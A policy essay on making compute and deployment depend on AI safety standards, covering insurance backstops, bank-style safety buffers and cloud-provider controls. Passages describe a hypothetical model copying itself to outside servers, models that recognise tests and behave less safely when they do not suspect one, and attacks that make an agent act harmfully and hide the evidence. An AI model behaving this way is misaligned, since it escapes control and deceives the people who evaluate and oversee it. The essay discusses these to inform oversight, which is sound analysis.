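# Making access to compute and deployment depend on AI safety standards, and the moral hazard of backstops

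## Two ways to deal with risks a developer cannot pay for

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. They need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and they earn most of their money by letting customers use those models. Some proposals for making AI safer would deny a developer compute, or stop it from releasing a model, until it has shown that it meets a safety standard. Other proposals would create a backstop, in which an insurer, a pool of companies or a government covers any damage from a model beyond what its developer could pay for. Economists have long worried that backstops lead to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will bear part of it.

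### Training, deployment and the chips behind them

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers pass huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjust those numbers until its outputs improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Engineers count the total compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Deployment means putting the model to use. Answering one user takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a developer may run many copies of a model for millions of users, and by 2024 most AI compute already went to deployment rather than training.

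Both activities need thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. Google, Amazon and Meta are big enough to own theirs. Most other developers rent, and Sastry and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China. This makes compute an attractive point of control. A chip is a physical object, and its owner can refuse to let someone use it. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

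Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the first half of that year it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, its biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they rent it computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists rental contracts worth at least $110 billion with Amazon up to April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. A cloud company that cut off an unsafe developer might therefore lose a major customer and damage its own investment, while also weakening a competitor.

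Deployment is external when outsiders can use the model and internal when only the developer's staff and systems can. Internal use is already extensive. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Serious harm could begin before any release. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, imagines a model that is still in testing when it copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late for that accident, but a condition on compute or internal use might apply early enough to prevent it.

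### Who bears the loss

A developer keeps the profit from a risky model, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in building it. The law usually deals with this through liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that when a large enough disaster bankrupts a developer, victims or taxpayers pay the rest, in effect subsidising the risks the developer took.

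Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that its developer has assets *A*, which are smaller than *L*. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, but the developer bears only *p* × *A*. The rest, *p* × (*L* − *A*), falls on others and is the size of the subsidy. For example, if a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion, of which the developer bears $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million would give society an expected net saving of $700 million, but on these figures alone it would leave the company $200 million worse off in expectation.

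These figures leave out other reasons for the developer to be careful. Its owners would also lose future profits, and its managers presumably do not want to cause a disaster. Trout doubts that limited assets are the main thing distorting the behaviour of frontier developers. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks two other problems matter more: the race for market share, and the fact that safety research costs one company money but also helps its competitors. If he is right, giving developers more to lose would not be enough by itself to make them careful.

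There are broadly two ways to deal with these risks. The first is to set an access condition before any harm occurs. This is a rule or contract term under which whoever controls compute or release withholds it until the developer meets a stated safety requirement. At present, companies largely decide for themselves whether safety is adequate. Anthropic, for instance, judges whether its own models are safe enough to release, and it warned investors that it might get this wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The second is to settle who pays afterwards, through liability, insurance or a government promise.

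Access conditions and damages require different information. To apply an access condition, somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is before it has done any harm, and a mistake means either blocking a safe model or letting through a dangerous one. A court that awards damages can look at what happened, but it acts only after the harm. A rule requiring payment can still change a developer's behaviour in advance if the developer expects that it would actually have to pay.

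### The terms of an insurance contract

Insurance is a contract in which one party takes on part of another's possible losses in exchange for a premium, paid in advance and usually yearly. Liability insurance, which covers what the insured party owes to others, matters most here because an AI accident would probably do its worst damage to outsiders.

An insurance policy's retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured party must pay itself, and its coverage limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a developer buys a policy with a retention of $100 million and a limit of $1 billion above that, and then causes $5 billion of harm. The developer pays the first $100 million, the insurer pays the next $1 billion, and the developer owes the remaining $3.9 billion. If it can find only $2 billion more, its victims will be left $1.9 billion short unless someone else pays. Insurance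 with a low limit therefore protects a company well against ordinary accidents but hardly at all against extreme ones.

Insurers buy insurance from other insurers, which is called reinsurance. It lets them write bigger policies than their own funds would support. Reinsurance works best when losses strike different customers at different times, but AI losses may not follow that pattern. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance start-up. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and many of those claims could end up with the same few reinsurers.

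### Care and activity

Harm depends on how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, which law-and-economics scholars call care and activity. In Trout's driving example, which follows the legal economist Steven Shavell, care is how cautiously a person drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. For a frontier developer, care would include testing a model, guarding it against theft and limiting what users can do with it. Activity would include how many powerful models it trains, how large they are and how widely it deploys them.

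A company can make each of its models safer and still become more dangerous overall by training more of them. If it halves the risk from each model but trains three times as many equally powerful models, the expected harm rises by half.

The tools also differ in whether they mainly affect a developer's level of care or its level of activity. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one can still charge more to a company that is larger or deploys more, so even crude premiums discourage activity, as Trout points out. They do little to reward care, because the careful company pays the same rate. A safety standard does roughly the opposite. It requires a given level of care for each model but may leave a developer that meets it free to train and release as many models as it likes, since only refusal or delay limits activity directly.

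### Three sizes of loss

A developer can pay for some losses. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, and EconoFact notes that the company is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay it. Ordinary liability can work for losses of this size because the company that caused the harm bears the whole cost.

Which risks fall into this class depends on the company and changes quickly. Based on finances in mid-2025, Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt the independent AI start-ups, except possibly Anthropic, which might raise more money. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times that liability, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases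 and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and a disaster bad enough to bring huge claims would probably drive away customers too. The amount it could pay victims is unknown, but it is probably well below $131.8 billion.

Only a pool of companies or a state can pay for losses above that level. Trout and colleagues judge that private insurance markets could cope, under strain, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything over $50 billion as "societal-scale", and governments would have to provide most of the money for such losses. For comparison, Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a destructive 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion.

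A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe may also be unable to insure against it. Insurers have long used a set of tests for whether they can cover a risk, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces to work by Berliner in 1982. Among other things, the loss should happen by chance, the insurer should be able to estimate how likely and how severe it is, and the largest possible loss should have a ceiling. An AI catastrophe does badly on the last two tests. According to CBS News' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that individual insurers, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to provide matching cover after a catastrophic incident.

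For the richest developers, commercial insurance adds little to the money available to victims. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and several frontier developers or their parent companies could probably pay more than that themselves. The loss may therefore pass almost directly from the developer to the state. When the damage covers a whole country, the taxpayers who fund the compensation are largely the people who suffered the harm.

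The last class contains losses that nobody could compensate, because no one would be left to pay, to be paid or to enforce the debt. Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Liability would add no deterrent in this case either, because it makes a company careful by adding damages to whatever it would lose anyway, and extinction would already take everything from its owners.

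Financial tools might still have some indirect use. Trout accepts that insurers cannot cover extinction but expects that work to prevent smaller AI catastrophes would also lower the risk of the largest, to the extent that they share causes. He also suggests that a government could charge developers in advance according to the danger they create. The charge would be a tax on risk, with no expectation of paying a claim. Both ideas seem reasonable, but the first fails wherever a developer can prevent small accidents without addressing the cause of the large one, and the second needs an estimate of a probability that nobody knows how to measure well. This class of loss has to be handled almost entirely through prevention, and withholding access to compute or deployment is one of the few methods that act on the danger directly.

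There is a case for using both access conditions and backstops, because conditions would make catastrophes rarer and backstops would pay for those that still happen. But the two could either support or undermine each other. An insurer with billions at stake has a reason to insist on a strict safety standard and to check that the developer keeps to it. However, a developer that expects someone else to pay has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and officials who have approved a model may find it hard to refuse a rescue when it fails.

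## What a safety buffer would be, and whether it can be verified

If access to compute and deployment depends on safety, developers need a safety requirement to meet. One candidate is a safety buffer, a required margin of testing, robustness, restrictions or money that grows with a model's estimated risk. A weak model with no access to outside systems might need a week of testing. A powerful one that can change live software might need months of testing by independent experts, and its developer might also have to cut it off from the internet.

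The idea of a safety buffer comes from banking. *Finalising Basel III* (2017), a guide from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, explains that banks fund their investments partly with debt, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. If a bank makes $100 million of loans using $90 million of deposits and $10 million of capital, and borrowers fail to repay $6 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors still get their money. Riskier banks need more capital. The rules multiply each asset's value by a risk weight, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital in proportion to that total.

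Money is the only ingredient of a safety buffer that can pay for harm after it happens. Testing helps only by revealing problems in time for someone to fix them, and restrictions make harm less likely or limit how far it spreads.

Engineers may build a bridge with a safety margin, so that it can carry several times the heaviest load they expect. They can do this because they measure load and strength in the same unit and can test steel samples to the breaking point. AI developers have no comparable unit, so nobody can say how many hours of testing would be twice what a given model needs.

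Most current company policies rely on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve published policies. OpenAI's policy, for instance, puts a model in its "High" category if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Two models on the same side of a threshold face the same rule, even if one is far more capable or more widely used, whereas a buffer could distinguish between them.

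### Mehta's proposal

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) sets out a detailed design. Bank supervisors use "macro-prudential" for rules aimed at risks that build up across a whole industry. The plan covers only internal deployment. Mehta starts there because developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, and few rules apply at that stage.

The plan has two layers. In the first, company staff, outside testers and researchers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which passes each report to a group of specialists who already have a response planned. The second layer sets the buffers using three scores.

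Mehta designed the plan as a voluntary pilot that might later become law. The two US agencies he suggests for the clearinghouse have no power to demand reports. The plan scores a model and limits how its developer may use it, but it does not ration cloud compute. Making access to compute depend on the scores would require a further rule, such as one requiring compute providers to audit a customer's scores before renting it chips.

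Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the compute that went into training the model. *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A powerful model in an isolated test environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for the most capable models. Officials would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed.

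Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, which the industry calls red-teaming. Each tester's hours *h* are worth more if the tester is independent (*ι*) and has good access to the model (*α*):

CRTH = the sum of *h* × *ι* × *α* over all testers

Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to fine-tune the model or train it further 0.7, an outside connection with raised usage limits 0.4, and an ordinary outside connection 0.2. Mehta calls these numbers placeholders. He would also discount hours spent on weaknesses that other testers have already explored.

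The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests use hostile prompts and long tasks to check whether the model keeps refusing dangerous requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no formula for combining these results.

A high ECAR, a low CRTH or a low ARS would raise the requirement. Developers whose failure would affect the whole industry would be in a stricter tier, as the largest banks are. The plan also borrows public disclosure, technically skilled supervisors and "living wills" from bank regulation. For AI, living wills would be advance plans for shutting down a dangerous model.

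Poor disclosure makes the requirement stricter. Evaluators give a best guess and a range for both autonomy and reach, and they base the buffer on the top of each range. The ranges are wider when a developer discloses less.

Requirements would also tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly and relax when it slowed. Mehta proposes guiding this with a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers has grown over recent weeks or quarters. The index also includes the dangerous-capability thresholds that models have crossed and the pace of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how much to tighten requirements. If a single model crossed a threshold declared in advance, they could tighten the controls on it immediately.

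ECAR measures autonomy against the industry leader, so it could miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its models, every value of *A* would stay the same, and combined ECAR would not change unless compute or reach also grew. If only the leader's model became more autonomous, all the other models' scores would fall even though they had become no safer. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a fixed scale would seem better for detecting a surge.

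The case for relaxing is also weaker than in banking. According to the Basel Committee, banks build up capital in good times so they can draw it down in bad ones. A developer would have no reason to lift restrictions in a crisis, and an existing model does not become less dangerous because progress elsewhere has slowed. Mehta's argument is partly political, because he thinks rules that loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

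### A worked example

Mehta applies the scores to an imaginary Model X, an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has broad access to tools and can work for long periods but cannot release code on its own, so Mehta scores its autonomy at 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). About 400 researchers use it. It can also write to the pipeline that checks and packages the company's code for other systems, which raises its reach to 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25).

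The best guess for ECAR is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵. Using the top of both ranges gives about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only under the higher, more cautious estimate.

Mehta attributes this to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy. But uncertainty about reach is enough to produce the same result. ECAR is 5.25 × 10²⁵, still in the top tier, with autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.25, but only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ with autonomy at 0.85 and reach at 0.15. This developer could therefore disclose everything about its tools and stay in the same tier. For the rule to encourage openness, evaluators would have to tell developers which missing information was raising their score.

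Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, because it refuses hostile prompts consistently but becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. All the limits are illustrative.

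The developer must therefore restrict the model's outgoing connections to an approved list, suspend its access to the code pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. It must also arrange a block of independent testing before anyone reconsiders the model's tier, because suspending pipeline access would reduce the model's reach and might otherwise move it to a lower tier immediately.

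Model X is 412 weighted hours short. Company staff with full access would need about 1,373 hours (412 ÷ 0.3) to close the gap, while fully independent testers with the same access would need 412. At 40 hours a week, that is about 34 weeks of work for one staff member or 10 for one independent tester, either of which would be cheap for a frontier developer.

Neither would make the model safer by itself. The total rises by the same amount whether the testers find nothing or find a serious flaw that nobody repairs. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer, and he intends the score to show how much uncertainty remains. Hours are a crude measure even of that, because a few hours from an exceptional tester may reveal more than hundreds from a weak one. He writes that the weighting should reflect testers' capability, but his formula has no term for it.

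The developer could also pass without more testing by moving its internal team into a separate contracting company, if evaluators gave that company the contractors' independence weight of 0.7. The team's 1,200 hours would then count as 840 instead of 360, and the total would reach 1,068.

The model would still fail on robustness, however the developer found the hours. Only the restrictions in the package reduce danger directly. A model that cannot write to the code pipeline cannot damage the company's software through it, no matter how long anyone has tested the model.

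Multiplying separate estimates may also hide the worst cases. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, study a similar calculation, in which expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times how far it spreads. A single attack can raise all three at once, they point out, because it makes the agent act harmfully, hides the evidence and gains access to more systems. In their simulation, which uses invented inputs, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of episodes but were behind 98% of the worst 1%. The same reasoning applies to Model X, so evaluators should estimate its reach during an attack, when it might be well above 0.25.

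### Holding money instead

A regulator could instead require a developer to hold money in reserve in case its models misbehave, and to hold more for riskier models.

Copying the bank rules exactly would achieve little, because capital is a source of funding rather than money set aside. A developer that raised all its money from shareholders would have plenty of capital even if it had spent every dollar on chips. To be useful to victims, the reserve would have to be cash or safe investments that the developer could not use for anything else.

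The regulator would also need a basis for setting the amount. A share of revenue would be easy to measure, but a model that only the company's staff use earns no revenue directly, so a developer's most capable model might require no reserve. The reserve might also be small compared with the money a developer already holds. A fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.3 billion, or 2.5% of the cash and short-term investments it held that September.

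A large enough reserve could pay for the damage from a cyberattack like NotPetya, though not from a pandemic. It would also give the owners more to lose, but perhaps not enough to change their decisions. The developer in the earlier example had $100 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. If its owners added a $50 billion reserve, the company's own expected loss would rise from $100 million to $150 million, so a $300 million safeguard that removed the risk would still cost it more than it saved. Liability alone would make the safeguard worth buying only if the company had more than $300 billion to lose.

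The cost of holding the reserve could influence the developer more. Suppose keeping $50 billion in safe investments instead of in its business loses the developer 2% a year in returns, or $1 billion. If the safeguard halved the required reserve, it would save $500 million a year and be well worth buying. But the developer would save just as much by persuading the regulator that the risk had halved when it had not.

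Nagaraj and Lee argue that money is the wrong kind of buffer for AI agents. Bank losses are all measured in money, so a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and a bank can make up its losses from later income. An AI agent might leak customers' data, move funds by mistake and break a regulation in one session. There is no agreed way to measure these harms in a single unit, and no payment can make the data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm.

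That seems right for catastrophes that kill very large numbers of people, but it is too strong as a general claim. Courts award damages for deaths and permanent injuries, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent them. The proof in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action in time, but sometimes they can, for example when a company holds large payments until a person approves them.

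### What an outsider can check

With either kind of buffer, somebody would have to check the developer's figures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders can verify now or in the near future: how much compute a developer uses and for what, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed a stated testing procedure. Auditors could inspect the company, software could keep records that are hard to falsify, chips could report their own activity, and legal protection could help employees speak up. Experts disagree most about the chips. Some think a chip-based system would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and others think it is impossible. Nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for outside parties.

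The raw inputs to Mehta's scores are much easier to check than the danger they are supposed to indicate. An auditor could confirm that Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, that testers worked 1,680 hours, and that the model has permission to write to the code pipeline. Scoring autonomy and reach requires judgement, and two honest evaluators might disagree. The robustness score is useful only if behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real work. An insurer's auditors would face the same limits.

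### How banks lowered their risk scores

Banks' experience suggests what could happen if developers calculated the figures that set their own requirements. From 2007, under an earlier version of the Basel rules, large German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Because the change took effect one loan portfolio at a time, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) could compare estimates for the same borrower in the same year. Estimates that affected required capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not.

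The banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew about the risk. If supervisors had used actual default rates, the required capital for these loans would have been 76% higher. The underestimates were largest where a bank had the most to gain from them.

Behn and colleagues found that the problem was worse in newly issued loans, so the banks were not simply lowering their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. They compare it to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. An AI developer could likewise improve its robustness score without falsifying anything, by training its models to do well on the particular tests that determine the score. The models' behaviour elsewhere might hardly change.

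The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank that calculates risk-weighted assets with its own models must use a figure of at least 72.5% of the result from the supervisors' standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Basel III also has a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk weights.

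Mehta wants a similar check on ECAR. Evaluators would score autonomy and reach from standard tables, developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could penalise serious misreporting. He does not say what percentage of the standard score should be the floor for AI. If Model X's score of 3.15 × 10²⁵ came from the standard tables and regulators used the banks' 72.5% floor, its developer could not report a score below about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

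A floor is only as reliable as the standard method used to set it. Behn and colleagues could detect the banks' underestimates because borrowers defaulted every year, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes to check a table of autonomy scores against. A simple rule like the leverage ratio, which needs no estimate of risk, might therefore suit AI better than it suits banking. For example, every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute could need the same minimum of independent testing, whatever its other scores.

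Floors also take time and political support. Britain plans to phase in the 2017 floor fully by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). In March 2026, American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk, which would remove one opportunity for gaming. But they rejected the floor for market risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that they had fought hard to get floors into the international agreement.

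### Tests that models recognise

A robustness score can mislead even if the developer is honest, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and tasks from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Of the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. These figures may overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly.

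The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on models' answers. *SayDo* (2026), a study of how safely models control robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and overall the researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

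Still, a gap of that size could decide whether a model passes. If the robustness score were the share of safe episodes, this model would score 0.76 when it suspected a test, just above Mehta's floor of 0.75, and 0.61 when it did not. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognise a test and reporting this alongside the results. Regulators could then give less weight to the tests that models recognise most easily and more to records of what a model did in real work inside the company.

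### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta himself names four ways the analogy fails. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet because the two sides must match, but no such rule applies to claims about a model's capabilities. Markets continuously reprice a bank's risk, and he sees no equivalent for AI developers. Credit cycles last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, which leaves officials less time to decide. And central banks can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has a comparable way to step in once a dangerous AI system has spread.

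Anthropic's shares have since begun trading publicly, so investors can now reprice at least one developer. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the share price probably reflects little of any harm to outsiders beyond that amount.

Mehta also considers the harsher objection that his scores are estimates built on other estimates, that the agency he has in mind is not inclined to enforce anything, and that the resemblance to bank ratios could create false confidence. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the bank rules, not their exact form, and that the scores are a starting point for measurement that the pilot would test and correct.

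That is a fair defence of running a pilot, but the exercises he describes would mostly test the reporting system. They would measure how quickly officials sort reports, how widely developers adopt fixes, how long a security breach lasts and how good the disclosures are. They would not show whether models with a high ECAR or a low robustness score cause more harm. To find out, someone would have to record the scores of many models and compare them with later incidents, including minor ones and near misses. Until someone does this, the case for the restrictions is stronger than the case for using these scores to trigger them.

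## Conditions on access to compute

A company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer before a dangerous model exists, but it is badly placed to judge whether a model is safe. A workable condition would probably have a regulator or an approved auditor judge safety, and have the compute provider withhold chips from any developer that lacked their approval.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers in regulating AI. As securers, they would protect models from theft and sabotage. As record keepers, they would store information on who used how much compute, which investigators could consult after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims. As enforcers, they would limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they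 keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

### How a condition would work

The provider would first check who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, which banks call a "know your customer" check. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these checks for customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Officials would revise the compute threshold as the technology changed, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. A provider can limit or suspend rented compute at any time, whereas a company that sells a chip loses control of it.

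Providers already collect names, addresses and payment details, but a customer can fake many of these. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks run on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Checking every customer this way would be slow and expensive, but very few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

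Next, the provider would look for training runs above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day and cross the threshold after 23 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take 58 days. The provider may not know the actual speed, but it knows that the customer cannot cross the threshold before day 23, so it could let the work begin and demand proof of approval by then.

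The developer would provide that proof as an attestation, a signed statement from the regulator or auditor that the developer has met the safety requirement. Because the model has not been trained at this stage, the attestation could not cover its finished behaviour, but it could cover the developer's security, its testing plans and the results from its previous model. A regulator could demand a second attestation partway through training, when there would be something to test, and a third before the developer used the chips to run the model for customers.

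The provider would then grant access, throttle it or cut it off. Throttling means supplying fewer chips or slower service, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank holding a suspicious payment while it investigates. It suits doubtful cases because it slows a training run without losing the work already done. With half the chips, a run takes roughly twice as long.

A compute provider can easily close a customer's whole account because it controls the machines, but stopping one dangerous model is much harder. The provider cannot currently tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data, so it might have to shut down safe models that millions of people use, or trust the developer to stop the right one.

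### What a provider can see

The limits on enforcement come from what providers normally know about their customers' work:

| Information | Examples | Can the provider see it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, internet address | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Who the customer is |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The largest run that was possible |
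| Data-centre readings | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Whether the customer is training a model or running one |
| Chip readings | How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | The same, with more precision |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, settings | Normally no | What the model is for and whether anyone tested it |

A provider can estimate the size of a run and often its type. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 would have kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little to the internet. They cite software that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model a computer was working on. But researchers mostly tested such tools on workloads they had created themselves, on a few types of hardware, and real customers' use varies more.

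Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every alarm went to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large workloads were frontier training runs, a detector that caught 95% of those runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the other workloads would raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. Providers would need to ask customers what they were doing and investigate the doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

A customer could also disguise its work, though this would probably slow it down. Training may be hard to recognise even when the customer isn't hiding it. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so it spends much of its training producing answers, as it would for paying users. A condition on total compute, whatever its use, would avoid this problem, but it would also apply to developers that were only serving a popular model.

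None of these records show whether a developer has done safety work. A month of expert testing may use very little compute, and from outside it looks like ordinary use. Special hardware might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular test without revealing its code or data, although Heim and colleagues say this needs more development. Even then, the provider would learn only that the test was run, and someone else would have to decide whether it was a good test.

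### The law in late 2026

American officials have concentrated on foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the department could then block certain customers or set conditions on their use of cloud services. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would need equivalent identity checks, according to JD Supra.

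Consultation on the draft rule closed in April 2024, and two years later the department was still processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*. The rule would not apply to American developers in any case.

The bureau went much further in November 2026, with a rule that took effect while the bureau was still collecting comments on it. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place, so a foreign data centre must get permission if it later starts renting them to such a company. Data centres that already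 had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The threshold is a computing rate equal to the maximum of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low by frontier standards. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 of them would need almost 13 years at full speed to train Mehta's hypothetical Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

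The bureau's legal power to do this is uncertain. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House but not the Senate, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

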